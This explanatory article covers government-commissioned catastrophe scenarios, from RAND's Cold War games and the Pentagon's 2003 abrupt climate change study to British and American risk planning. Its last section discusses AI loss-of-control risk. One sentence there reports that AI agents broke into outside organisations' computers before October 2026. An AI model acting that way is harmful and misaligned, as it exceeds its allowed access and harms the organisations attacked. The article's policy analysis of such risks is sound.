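# Government-commissioned catastrophe scenarios and their effect on policy, from abrupt climate change to advanced AI

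## What is a government-commissioned catastrophe scenario?

A government-commissioned catastrophe scenario is an imagined account of a sudden, severe and usually unlikely event, which a government pays for to examine how the state would respond. Some are written reports, and others are exercises in which participants make the decisions that ministers or generals would face. Their subjects have ranged from nuclear war and smallpox to abrupt climate change and, more recently, AI systems that outperform human experts. Their writers nearly always deny that they are predicting anything, so whether the event later happened is a poor test of a scenario's quality.

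The method took shape in the early Cold War at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force. In the mid-1950s, RAND's mathematics and social science divisions built rival versions of a "Cold War Game". According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history based on RAND's archives, the mathematicians went first. Their game had strict rules, nineteen countries, simple five-commodity economies and fixed percentages of loss for a hydrogen-bomb attack. The social scientists thought this ridiculous. In their version, area specialists played governments and could try almost anything, referees rejected implausible moves, and a committee called "Nature" introduced deaths, famines and inventions that no government controls. They played it four times between February 1955 and April 1956, the last time with three senior State Department officers taking part.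 Players used nuclear weapons more than once in the mathematicians' game, in one round as an early move, but never in the social scientists' version. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes this difference to realism, which made players feel the weight of their choices. That may be right, but the games also differed in rules, players and length, so the safer inference is that games on the same subject can yield opposite lessons depending on their design and players.

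The looser version spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and, as a possible training tool, to the State Department. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959), two of its inventors, claimed that it helped with teaching, testing a strategy before using it in the real world, and finding research questions. Bloomfield (1959), a political scientist who ran such games at MIT, was more guarded in *Political Gaming*. He wrote that the clearest successes were in teaching, and called the idea of predicting the future this way "the ultimate temerity". The written scenario has similar origins. SRI's *Scenario planning*, a short history by a research institute that adapted the technique for business, traces it to Herman Kahn, a futurist at RAND. *The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn later founded, defines a scenario as an attempt to describe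 in some detail a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. Working through the sequence helps the analyst sense where a different choice would have changed the outcome.

### Studies, exercises, drills and forecasts

A *scenario study* is a written account of a possible future, meant to test plans rather than predict events. A recent example is *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers. For the first edition, in 2023, officials chose five important uncertainties about AI and gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. They discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and had experts vote for the five most varied and informative. The 2026 edition adds a sixth uncertainty and again has five scenarios. It leaves any action by the UK government out of all five, so that a department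 can add its own policy to each scenario and see how the policy fares.

A *tabletop exercise* is a discussion in which participants play decision-makers in an unfolding fictional crisis. In Dark Winter, a famous example from June 2001, former senior US officials played the National Security Council during a smallpox attack. *Exercise Descriptions*, a training text from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), distinguishes a basic tabletop, in which the scenario stays fixed while the group works through a list of problems, from a more advanced one, in which a facilitator keeps changing the situation with written messages, simulated telephone calls or video. According to the same text, a *game* usually adds rules and two or more competing teams.

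In a *full-scale drill*, people and equipment move in real time. Fire crews, ambulances and hospitals might all respond to a mock chemical spill, for example. FEMA calls this a full-scale exercise and uses "drill" for something smaller, such as one organisation practising an evacuation. Officials in a tabletop exercise can discover that two agencies both think they are in charge, but they are much less likely to discover that the radios do not work.

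A *forecast* states how likely something is. A *reasonable worst case* is the most severe version of a risk that planners judge plausible enough to prepare for. One entry in Britain's public list of national risks contains both. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government forecasts a 5–25% chance of a catastrophic pandemic from an unknown pathogen over the next five years. For the reasonable worst case, which excludes "highly unlikely extremes", the entry assumes that half the population falls ill. That figure is a basis for planning rather than what officials expect to happen, and according to the guide, the true share could be higher or lower.

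### Planning without probabilities

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country faces a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that would cost it 1 trillion dollars. The expected cost is the probability times the loss:

1/1,000 × $1,000 billion = $1 billion a year.

This figure is useful to a finance ministry. If a precaution would halve the risk, it would save an expected 500 million dollars a year, which the ministry can compare with the precaution's price. But a certain loss of 1 billion dollars every year has the same expected cost, and so does a 1-in-10 yearly chance of losing 10 billion. A country could budget for the certain loss, while the trillion-dollar disaster might need emergency powers, closed ports and soldiers in hospitals. A scenario makes people work out who should order these measures in the first week, under what law and with whose staff, which they can't learn from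 the expected cost.

The expected cost also depends on the event's probability, which planners can estimate from records for a flood. For an event that has never happened, experts might disagree over whether the yearly chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, which puts the expected cost anywhere from 10 million to 10 billion dollars. The Government Office for Science calls this deep uncertainty, meaning that planners do not know even the range of possible outcomes and that more data will not settle the matter. It therefore gives no likelihoods for its five AI scenarios. Planners can still test a plan against all five. If it works in every one, it is worth having whichever scenario is closest to the truth, and if it fails in three, it should be reconsidered.

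If a scenario leaves out probabilities, a government cannot use it alone to decide how much to spend or which disaster to prepare for first. The scenario may also distort these decisions, since vivid detail makes one danger easy to picture and, as the Hudson Institute concedes, may do little or nothing for the possibilities it leaves out. Designers of an exercise may also choose assumptions because they are severe. Lakoff writes in *Unprepared*, a study of health emergencies, that Dark Winter's designers chose a rate of smallpox transmission because it would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely.

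The Hudson text addresses a related complaint, that scenarios can be so unrealistic that they mislead. It argues that the critic doesn't know the future either, and that an implausible scenario is a fault in that scenario, not in the method. This is a fair but incomplete answer. RAND once checked some of its games against events. *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games* (Brown and Paxson, 1975) compared the American and Soviet forces that players had planned in 1962 with the forces the two countries actually built over the following ten years. Unforeseen changes in policy and technology were among the main reasons for the differences, and the players had been seeking orientation rather than a forecast. Still, if people who use scenarios never have to show that they matched what happened, the method needs some other test. For a government that has paid for a scenario,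 the natural test is whether the state did anything differently afterwards.

### Who pays and who runs it

Much of the writing on this subject treats every well-known exercise as the government's own. Four arrangements are worth separating.

- **Commissioned by a government.** An official body pays outsiders to do the work, as the Pentagon did for a study of abrupt climate change in 2003. In the early 2000s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, likewise hired RAND to design and run a national programme of public health exercises, Lakoff reports.
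- **Run by a government.** Officials design and manage the thing themselves. The Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency ran a crisis game on Vietnam called Sigma I-64 on 6–9 April 1964, with three teams of about fifteen players each, according to the catalogue of the Hoover Institution, which holds the papers.
- **Run for officials by an outside body.** A think tank or university invites serving or former officials to play. Dark Winter belongs here: three non-governmental institutes organised it.
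- **Wholly private.** A company or institute works for its own purposes. Royal Dutch Shell and DuPont both used SRI's approach to scenarios in their business planning.

The first and third arrangements are hard to tell apart because in both, outsiders write the scenario and officials take part. In the first, a government office wants an answer enough to pay for it, and somebody there has to receive the result. In the third, the outsiders invite the officials and often have a case to make. Dark Winter's designers said openly that they wanted to raise awareness of biological weapons among senior security experts and to "catalyze actions". That aim is respectable, but if the officials leave alarmed, their alarm is partly evidence that the exercise was well designed.

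One body can also pay for an exercise that another runs, so the funder and the organizer need to be identified separately. Hermann notes in *The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* that federal grants pay for most of the major exercises in which American fire departments take part, while state bodies administer them.

### From commission to implementation

A scenario changes what a state does only through several steps. Someone commissions it, the work yields a product, the product reaches an audience, someone in that audience makes a decision, the decision receives funding, and officials carry it out. Showing that each step happened requires its own kind of evidence.

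| Link | What would show that it held |
|---|---|
| Commission | A contract or written request that names the office that asked, and why |
| Product | The study itself, or an after-action report: the record of what an exercise showed and what needs correcting |
| Audience | Attendance lists, briefing records, internal memos in which officials cite the work |
| Decision | An order, law or plan that takes up a finding, with signs that officials had not already settled on it |
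| Budget | Money or posts for that decision, beyond what earlier plans contained |
| Implementation | Stocks in warehouses, staff in post, a later drill or real emergency in which the new arrangement worked |

The link to a decision is the hardest to establish, because a policy that follows a scenario might have been adopted anyway. Officials sometimes commission a study because they have already decided on a policy and want support for it.

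The Pentagon's Vietnam war games show that a scenario can reach senior officials without changing policy. In *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, Schneider and Ganz (2024) reviewed the records of the whole Sigma series, which ran from 1962 to 1967. Each game took nearly 1,000 hours of work to design and run, and the players included the national security adviser and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In game after game, bombing failed to break North Vietnam and the United States sank into a long and costly war. The reports reached cabinet officials, and George Ball, the under-secretary of state, cited one of the games in a 1964 letter to his superior that argued against air attacks. That letter is some of the best evidence one could expect that a scenario reached its audience. Yet Schneider and Ganz found little sign that the series altered any major decision,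 even though the players had foreseen the war fairly well. They also found nothing to show that the results got past the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to President Johnson. McNamara and others who disliked the findings attacked the design of the games.

The Sigma games were secret and got no press coverage, but they did get *policy attention*, meaning the time, staff, money and formal decisions that a government gives to an issue. Schneider and Ganz compare them with recent games that American think tanks have run on a war over Taiwan. The *Wall Street Journal* and national television covered these games, and members of Congress played in one. Schneider and Ganz wrote that, as of September 2024, the United States had neither enlarged its stocks of munitions nor changed its commitments to Taiwan in response. The time that members of Congress spent playing counts as policy attention,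 but it is less than the Sigma games got. Press coverage is therefore weak evidence for any link after the product, though it is the easiest evidence to collect.

In 1984, John Kingdon set out what is now political scientists' standard account of how an issue gets a government's attention. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, gives a short primer. Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently of one another. The *problem stream* contains the issues that compete for policymakers' attention, the *policy stream* contains the proposals that experts and officials have worked out, and the *politics stream* includes elections, interest groups and the public mood. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, perhaps after a focusing event (a sudden real event that moves an issue up the agenda), and a determined advocate, whom Kingdon called a policy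 entrepreneur, can join the three streams.

A catastrophe scenario mostly affects the problem stream. It can also add to the policy stream if it includes worked-out remedies, but it has little influence on the politics stream, where people had the power to ignore the Sigma findings. The framework is more useful as a vocabulary than as a testable theory, since almost any outcome can be explained afterwards as streams meeting or failing to meet. DeLeo and colleagues report that critics have long faulted its users for not defining or measuring its main concepts consistently.

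Later scholars have also split Kingdon's single window in two. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes a version by Herweg and colleagues in which a problem and a solution come together on the agenda in the first window, and the second determines whether the government adopts a policy, which depends partly on vetoes and party numbers. Implementing the policy is a further stage with its own obstacles. Signé also describes work by Schiff (2024), which found that public attention to AI on social media led the attention of policymakers in the US Congress, but only when people were discussing its economic side. Public discussion of AI's ethical implications had no such influence, even though policymakers' own interest in them was growing.

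## What did the Pentagon's 2003 study of abrupt climate change achieve?

*An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications* (Schwartz and Randall, 2003) describes a scenario in which global warming shuts down a system of Atlantic currents in 2010, and much of the northern hemisphere turns colder, drier and windier within ten years. The Pentagon paid for the study, and in February 2004 several news outlets reported it as a suppressed prediction. There is very little evidence that the study changed anything the US government did.

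### The commission

Andrew Marshall ordered the study. He was 82, was nicknamed "Yoda", and had run the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank, since 1973. He had also led a sweeping review of the armed forces for Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary (Sealey, *Rumsfeld's weather report*, 2004). According to *Making Sense of Abrupt Climate Change, or What Would Yoda Do?* (2004), he hired the consultants after reading a National Research Council report on abrupt climate change. That 2002 report concluded that such changes were "not only possible but likely in the future" (quoted in WBUR, *Abrupt Climate Change*, 2004).

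Marshall told the Associated Press in February 2004 that he wanted to explore whether countries hit by rapid climate change would suffer or benefit, whether they would become more or less stable, and what kinds of climate American forces might meet abroad. The Pentagon paid Global Business Network, a scenario-planning consultancy in California, about $100,000 for the study, which Peter Schwartz and Doug Randall wrote there. Schwartz had been head of planning at Shell (Mignone and Drapeau, 2007, *Climate of Subtle Conflict*).

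This makes it a government-commissioned study in the strict sense, although its records are inconsistent. In the text, Schwartz and Randall name their firm and the Office of the Secretary of Defense as partners. The catalogue form attached to the Defense Department's copy lists the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in Pasadena as the organisation that did the work, and leaves the sponsor field blank.

The dates conflict too. The title page is dated October 2003, and West Side Spirit's *The Day After Tomorrow* says the authors gave the report to Marshall that month. But Marshall's spokesman, Lieutenant Commander Daniel Hetlage, told the Associated Press that the Pentagon commissioned it in October and that the authors finished it in February 2004. February can't be right for the main text, because a writer on Daily Kos, a political blog, quoted *Fortune* magazine's article about the report on 28 January.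 *Fortune* also said the report was completed in late 2003, in a passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *Pentagon warns Bush* (2004). Hetlage may have been thinking of the public release, which beSpacific, a research blog, dates to early February.

His October date for the commission is harder to dismiss. A joke in the scenario about French doctors staying on duty in August presumably refers to the heatwave of August 2003, so the writing continued after that summer. Most likely, Marshall's office commissioned the scenario during 2003, received a text in October or a little later, showed it to *Fortune* by January and released it generally in February.

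### From ocean currents to war

The scenario starts from the thermohaline circulation, a set of ocean currents driven by differences in heat and salt. Warm, salty surface water flows north through the Atlantic, cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and returns south at depth. The sinking draws more warm water north. Fresh water is lighter than salt water, so if melting ice and heavier rain dilute the northern Atlantic enough, less water sinks and less warm water arrives. Northern Europe can then cool while the planet as a whole warms.

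Schwartz and Randall described three past cold periods and modeled their scenario on the one of middle severity, an event 8,200 years ago. Greenland cooled by roughly 5°F after a long warm period, and the cold lasted about a century. In the most severe of the three, the Younger Dryas, which began about 12,700 years ago, Greenland cooled by at least 27°F and the cold lasted 1,300 years. The Little Ice Age, from about 1300 to 1850, was far milder than the Younger Dryas.

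The study's scenario is set in the near future. The world warms by 0.5°F per decade until 2010. In 2007 a storm breaks through the Dutch levees and makes The Hague unliveable. In 2010 the North Atlantic's circulation collapses after about sixty years in which the water slowly became less salty. Over the following decade average annual temperatures fall by up to 5°F (2.8°C) in Asia and North America and by up to 6°F (3.3°C) in northern Europe, while parts of Australia, South America and southern Africa warm by up to 4°F. Northern Europe loses nearly 30% of its rainfall, and drought persists for most of the decade in important farming regions.

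The study's figures are not always consistent. In one passage, the worst-hit regions warm by as much as 2°F per decade before 2010. Two paragraphs later, some places are warming by 0.5°F per year, or 5°F per decade.

In the scenario, changes in the weather lead to war by reducing "carrying capacity", the number of people the Earth can support through its natural, social and economic systems. Crop yields fall by 10–25%. Because the world has only five or six major grain-growing regions, it has too little surplus to cover bad harvests in several of them at once, and carrying capacity drops below the existing population. Governments first try treaties and trade embargoes, then fight. For this last step, Schwartz and Randall relied on Steven LeBlanc, a Harvard archaeologist, who argued that people forced to choose between starving and raiding have always raided.

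States with wealth and reserves, chiefly the United States and Australia, take a "defensive" approach, strengthening their borders and keeping their resources for themselves. Others go on the "offensive", such as Japan, which needs energy to desalinate water and looks to Russia's oil and gas on Sakhalin Island. In the scenario's timetable, China intervenes in Kazakhstan in 2018 to protect pipelines, France and Germany skirmish over access to the Rhine in 2022, and American and Chinese naval forces confront each other in the Gulf in 2025. By then several more countries have nuclear weapons, including Germany and Japan.

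The climate half of this argument had a real past event and a known mechanism behind it. The political half is much weaker. Schwartz and Randall mentioned a long academic debate over whether scarcity can cause wars between states by itself or only triggers conflicts that have other roots. They then set the debate aside, because it seemed "undeniable" to them that severe environmental problems would increase conflict. On their own account, LeBlanc had found that advanced states steadily lowered the death toll of war over the last three centuries. Their answer was that all this progress "could collapse". Perhaps it could, but they gave no reason to expect armies rather than, say, rationing and grain purchases. (Scholars also dispute whether describing climate change in these terms encourages military responses to it.)

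The scientists whom Schwartz and Randall interviewed supported the project but gave two cautions, which appear on the first page. The changes would most likely happen in a few regions, not globally, and their magnitude might be considerably smaller. Schwartz and Randall added that the risk was "uncertain and quite possibly small". By the end of the study, however, they wrote that the question was when abrupt change would happen, not whether it would, and they called its effects "inevitable". They also differed from each other in interviews. Borenstein (2004), in *U.S.: Climate change could cause global woe*, reported Schwartz as saying that the scenario could play out in the next five to fifteen years. Randall called it "an unlikely event" and said that the Pentagon often thinks the unthinkable, "and that's all this was".

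The study ends with seven preliminary recommendations for the United States:

1. Improve the climate models used to predict abrupt change.
2. Build models of its ecological, economic, social and political effects.
3. Develop measures of how vulnerable each country is.
4. Identify and carry out "no-regrets" strategies, such as better water management, which are worth having whatever the climate does.
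5. Set up response teams and rehearse for mass migration, epidemics and shortages of food and water.
6. Study local effects, particularly in the main food-growing regions.
7. Explore geo-engineering, for instance by releasing hydrofluorocarbons, which trap heat, to offset the cooling.

Five of the seven recommendations ask for more research. None names an agency, a sum of money or a deadline. The list does not include cutting emissions, although the authors elsewhere described emission controls as worthwhile. Even an official fully persuaded by the scenario would have had very few specific measures to approve. In Kingdon's terms, the study added a vivid item to the problem stream but almost no proposals to the policy stream.

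### Was the study secret?

*Fortune* was the first major outlet to cover the report, in an article by David Stipp called "The Pentagon's Weather Nightmare". Stipp wrote that the report was unclassified, that the Pentagon had agreed to share it with the magazine, and that it was not intended as a forecast. In the passage that Sealey quotes, he suggested that Marshall's concern might signal "a sea change" in the debate about global warming and embolden policymakers to tighten fuel-economy standards.

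The coverage changed on 22 February 2004, when the *Observer*, a British Sunday newspaper, ran the story under the headline "Now the Pentagon tells Bush: climate change will destroy us". The Mail & Guardian's republished version, *Disaster looms* (2004), attributes the warnings to a "secret report, suppressed by United States defence chiefs". The article used "could" for the broadest claims, such as that climate change could cost millions of lives, but presented some of the most striking details as certain, saying that major European cities *will* sink beneath rising seas and that Britain will have a Siberian climate by 2020. Two days after the *Observer* story, Agence France-Presse (2004) repeated the claim that defence chiefs had covered up the report for four months.

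The *Observer*'s claim that the study was secret was wrong. *Fortune* had published its article, with the Pentagon's cooperation, more than three weeks earlier. *Apocalyptic Pentagon report on global warming could spur action on Capitol Hill* (2004) called the claim erroneous within days, and the Defense Department's catalogue form marks the study as unclassified and approved for public release. The *Observer* could fairly have written that the Pentagon had done little to publicize it. Even Fincham, writing on the US government's own climate website, says the office "quietly released" the report.

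Meanwhile, the Pentagon was distancing itself from the study. Marshall, who had declined an interview with *Fortune*, issued a brief statement that much of what the study predicted "is still speculation". Hetlage told the Associated Press that the report did not fully satisfy Marshall's needs and that the office would not pass it to Rumsfeld. Randall told Borenstein that the exercise did not reflect any change in the Bush administration's view of climate change.

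Hetlage's remarks are the most direct evidence on whether the study reached anyone with the power to act on it, and they indicate that it did not. However, he spoke a few days after the *Observer* had used the study to embarrass a president who was sceptical of global warming, so the Pentagon had a motive to play it down. Staff can also pass on an idea without forwarding a document. But a claim that the study influenced Rumsfeld needs support from a memo, a briefing record or at least a recollection, and the press accounts from 2004 contain none of these. George Ball's letter of 1964 is that sort of evidence for the Vietnam war games.

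### Looking for the study in later policy

The Pentagon study may have helped persuade the Senate Commerce Committee to approve $60 million for research on abrupt warming in March 2004. NRDC's *Global Warming and Sudden Climate Change* (2004) reported the approval alongside news of the study. The timing fits, and the funding matches the study's first recommendation. However, the National Research Council had given senators a reason to fund such research two years earlier, and the committee's approval did not guarantee that researchers would receive the money.

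The Pentagon's own planning is better evidence of the study's effect. The department set out its strategy every four years in a Quadrennial Defense Review. The 2006 review was the first after the study, and Rumsfeld was still defense secretary and Marshall still ran his office. It did not directly address climate change as a security threat. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Defense Department Says Climate Change is a Significant Threat to National Security* (2010), the 2010 review was the first to do so. If the study alone had influenced the department's planning, the 2006 review should have shown some sign of it.

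In April 2007 CNA (2007), a nonprofit research organisation, published a report that did have a visible effect, *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change*, written with a panel of eleven retired generals and admirals that CNA had convened. Climate Diplomacy, a website on climate and foreign policy, describes the report as key in generating policy attention in Washington. Its fifty references do not include Schwartz and Randall's study, though they do include Al Gore's *An Inconvenient Truth*, the National Research Council's report on abrupt change, and a different article from October 2003 about global warming's possible "chilling effect" on the military. CNA discussed abrupt change in an appendix, as "a wild card", but was mainly worried there about ice sheets breaking up and raising the sea. It added that climate models run on the 2007 scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel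 on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, projected no such event.

CNA may well have known about the 2003 study and left it out because of its reputation, so the missing citation proves little by itself. Mignone and Drapeau, reviewing the CNA report in the month it appeared, recalled that Schwartz and Randall had met "some ridicule" for a report that resembled a Hollywood thriller. They thought the CNA report was more useful because it concentrated on probable near-term outcomes. The 2003 study may therefore have influenced CNA as an example of what to avoid, though this is a guess.

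CNA's influence on the law is much easier to trace. In May 2007, a month after its report, the House of Representatives approved a section on climate change for the annual defence bill. The Senate passed what appears to be identical language on 1 October, and *Defense bill climate change language* (Siegel, 2007) reproduces the text. CNA had recommended that the next Quadrennial Defense Review examine how well the military could respond to climate change, "in particular, preparedness for natural disasters from extreme weather events". The bill requires the same examination and includes that phrase word for word. Either the drafters worked from CNA's recommendations or both groups used a common text.

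| | Schwartz and Randall, 2003 | CNA, 2007 | Defence bill as the Senate passed it, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate assumed | Atlantic circulation collapses in 2010, followed by a decade of northern cooling | Projected warming over 30–40 years, with abrupt change in an appendix | Mid-range projections of the IPCC's 2007 assessment |
| Main request | More research, plus rehearsals and no-regrets measures | Guidance for military planners and a review of capabilities | Guidance for military planners and a review of capabilities |
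| Vehicle | None named | National security and defence strategies, next Quadrennial Defense Review | The same documents, as a legal duty |

The requirement to use mid-range projections conflicts with the approach of the 2003 study, since a collapse of the Atlantic circulation in 2010 was far from a mid-range scenario. The bill also directed the Pentagon to use "appropriate and available" studies of the strategic effects of climate change, so planners could have consulted Schwartz and Randall, though nothing in the section referred to their study.

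The provision became law in January 2008 as part of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 110–181* (2008). Department of Defense briefing slides from March 2010 cite it as the section that required the 2010 review to consider climate change. *The Climate for Climate Change in the QDR*, from CNAS, a Washington think tank that followed the process, gives the same origin. The review itself described climate change as a possible "accelerant of instability or conflict". This is close to the CNA report's "threat multiplier" and has little in common with a sudden freeze.

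Several other events are likelier explanations than the study for why Congress acted in 2007. CNA cited Hurricane Katrina, which struck the Gulf coast in August 2005, as the kind of disaster that could bring more work for an already stretched military, and the bill singles out the task of disaster preparedness. The IPCC published its new assessment in stages during 2007, including one part a week before the CNA report, and the bill relies on it by name. The elections of November 2006 had also given the Democrats control of both houses, a change in the politics stream that no scenario could have produced.

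*National Security and Climate Change in Perspective* (Campbell and Parthemore, 2008) traces the treatment of climate and the environment as security issues back to the 1970s, but does not mention the 2003 study. It quotes Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, who in 1990 called environmental destruction a new threat to national security. Campbell and Parthemore wrote that government inaction followed President Bush's rejection of the Kyoto climate treaty in 2001, and they dated the new momentum from 2006, beginning with Gore's film. They were introducing their own climate scenarios, one of them catastrophic, so the scenario the Pentagon had paid for five years earlier would have been an obvious predecessor to cite if they had thought it important.

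The study may have worked more indirectly, by making it respectable for people in defence to talk about climate change. Monthly Review's *The Pentagon and Climate Change* (2004) describes the report as having "riveted public attention". Mignone and Drapeau still remembered the headlines three years later, but they also remembered the ridicule, which would have made the subject less respectable. Katrina, Gore's film, a change of majority and the IPCC assessment all came within about two years. It is very hard to divide the credit among them, and the 2003 study isn't needed to explain what Congress did.

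### The Atlantic circulation and the Office of Net Assessment since

The circulation did not collapse in 2010, but this doesn't count against Schwartz and Randall, who had said they were not making a prediction. Climate scientists still consider a collapse a real danger, though they disagree about how great it is. Baker and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in February 2025, used 34 climate models to simulate extreme warming and extreme inflows of fresh water. The circulation weakened in every model but never collapsed completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. The team concluded that a collapse this century was unlikely.

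Later in 2025, Drijfhout and colleagues, in *Environmental Research Letters*, examined model runs that continue beyond 2100. Under high emissions, the deep sinking in the northern Atlantic eventually shut down in every model. It also shut down in some runs with lower emissions. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerned a complete collapse within this century rather than a shutdown of the northern part over a longer period. Neither result gives much support to a collapse that makes Europe resemble Siberia within ten years.

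Marshall retired in 2015. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to close the Office of Net Assessment, reassign its staff and plan how to rebuild the office in line with the department's strategic priorities.

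## How does a catastrophe scenario enter official planning?

The Pentagon's study of abrupt climate change gave no agency a task, a budget or a deadline. A scenario is more likely to change plans if the government already has a procedure for receiving it and officials whose job is to act on it. Britain's procedure starts with a national risk assessment, while the United States relies more on a programme of exercises and on individual laws. Neither country appears to have taken advanced AI all the way through its procedure.

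### From sponsor to corrective action

British planning for floods illustrates the whole route:

1. A sponsor inside government proposes the danger for inclusion, usually after consulting scientists and emergency planners.
2. The danger gets an entry in the national risk assessment. Flooding has three: from the sea, from rivers and from surface water.
3. The entry supplies a planning assumption. For rivers, planners assume a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.
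4. One department owns the risk. For floods in England, it is the environment department.
5. Officials turn the assumption into a capability target, such as the number of people that local services must be able to evacuate and shelter.
6. Somebody pays for the boats, pumps and staff.
7. An exercise tests the arrangements. In 2011, Exercise Watermark rehearsed severe flooding across England and Wales.
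8. Someone lists the corrective actions and checks that the responsible bodies complete them.

A scenario can stall at any of these points. Including a risk in the risk assessment does not fund preparations for it, so the department responsible must pay for them from its own budget or persuade the Treasury to do so. Corrective actions are also easy to neglect once an exercise is over, as Britain's pandemic exercises before Covid-19 showed.

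### Britain's national risk assessment

The UK government keeps its main assessment, the National Security Risk Assessment, classified. It published the latest public version, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026. The register has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios.

In the UK, the department responsible for each risk prepares a reasonable worst-case scenario and scores its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, and a 5 means a chance above 25%. The government assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years but attacks over two, because malicious threats change faster. Panels of experts, each with an independent chair, then challenge each department's work.

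*National Resilience Planning Assumptions* set out the worst cases for which the state should prepare. Officials compare the country's preparedness with these assumptions across 23 response capabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). In 2026 they had a separate team challenge this comparison for the first time. The UK Government's response to the Covid-19 Inquiry describes further arrangements for catastrophic risks. The Cabinet Office and the departments responsible for these risks jointly chair boards that can refer problems to ministers. The Cabinet Office has also written a central plan for each catastrophic risk, which suggests when the Cabinet Office should take over the response.

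The system's best-known failure was its planning for a pandemic before Covid-19. The reasonable worst case was based on influenza, so the plans built on it suited a different disease. Planners now consider five routes of transmission, and a review of the method is looking at using several scenarios for a risk instead of one. A single scenario is easier to pass down to hospitals and councils, but any mistakes in it carry over into their plans.

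The other weakness is that the government mostly assesses itself. The comparison across the 23 capabilities is internal, so outsiders can't see which ones fell short. The Cabinet Office has promised independent panels to examine plans for the largest crises, and ran a pilot in December 2025.

### AI in the British system

AI first appeared in the National Risk Register in August 2023. Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023) quotes Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complaining that the document "barely mentioned" AI. In July 2026 Jones, by then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, updated Parliament as the new edition came out. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* announced seven additions, including cyber attacks on water, police and data systems, which AI makes easier to carry out. None of the additions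 the government has described is a loss of control over AI.

The UK government classes AI itself as a *chronic* risk, one that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. An *acute* risk is a distinct event that needs an emergency response. *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks and uses a different method from the register's. Departments that own acute risks must show how AI could make them worse, but AI as a whole has no impact score of the kind used to classify risks as catastrophic. The government has published no worst-case scenario for loss of control that officials could use to measure the country's preparedness. The classified assessment may contain one, since the public register omits some sensitive subjects.

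In February 2026, parliamentarians asked the government whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios and, in a separate question, what mechanisms coordinated preparation across government. Answering the first question for the Cabinet Office, Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not commit to including the scenarios but disclosed that the science and technology department's own register of AI risks already had them. Answering the second, Narayan (2026), a junior technology minister, described in *Artificial Intelligence* research by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and a consortium distributing up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. Narayan named no coordinating mechanism. At that point, loss of control was on one department's register and received some research funding, but no department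 was publicly responsible for planning the response.

There is a case for leaving loss of control of AI out of the main register. The House of Lords Library notes that experts have identified theoretical pathways to loss of control, but that its likelihood and impact are uncertain. Scoring it might make a guess look like a measurement. The government also prepares for consequences that many risks share, so a plan for a national power cut is useful whether a storm or an AI system causes it.

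Uncertainty alone does not keep a risk off the register, which already includes a pandemic from an unknown pathogen despite the wide range of its estimated likelihood. A plan for power cuts does not cover the problems specific to AI, such as how to find every running copy of a system, who may order a company to switch it off, and what to do if the company is abroad.

By October 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers, the government had moved closer to such a plan. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan, now minister for AI, announced a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. The culture and digital department, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute will work out how to contain them (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Nuala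 Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that the package had no timetable and put no obligation on developers (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Her criticism is fair, though a response team can start work without new powers over companies.

### The American exercise programme and the 2022 Act

In 1988 President Reagan told FEMA to coordinate emergency exercises, but his order did not require any on a national scale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026). TOPOFF, a series of exercises for senior officials, began in 2000. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that federal agencies had held two of these exercises but were still largely unprepared for Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

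Congress responded in 2006 with a law that requires FEMA to hold national exercises at least every two years and to track remedial actions afterwards. The exercises test the national preparedness goal, which sets out the capabilities the country should have. The current exercise, National Level Exercise 2026, began in April and will end in 2027. In its scenario, a transnational terrorist organisation helps carry out cyberattacks that damage infrastructure.

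A programme of this kind mostly tests arrangements for disasters that agencies already expect. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, was meant to widen the range. It defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously harm or set back human civilisation worldwide, and an existential risk as one that could end in human extinction. The Act requires three things:

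- The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA must coordinate an assessment of these risks. The first was due within a year, and a new one is due every ten years.
- The department must add an annex to the federal government's operational plans, with a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs after a catastrophe.
- FEMA must lead an exercise to test the strategy. The U.S. Code sets the deadline at one year after the department adds the annex.

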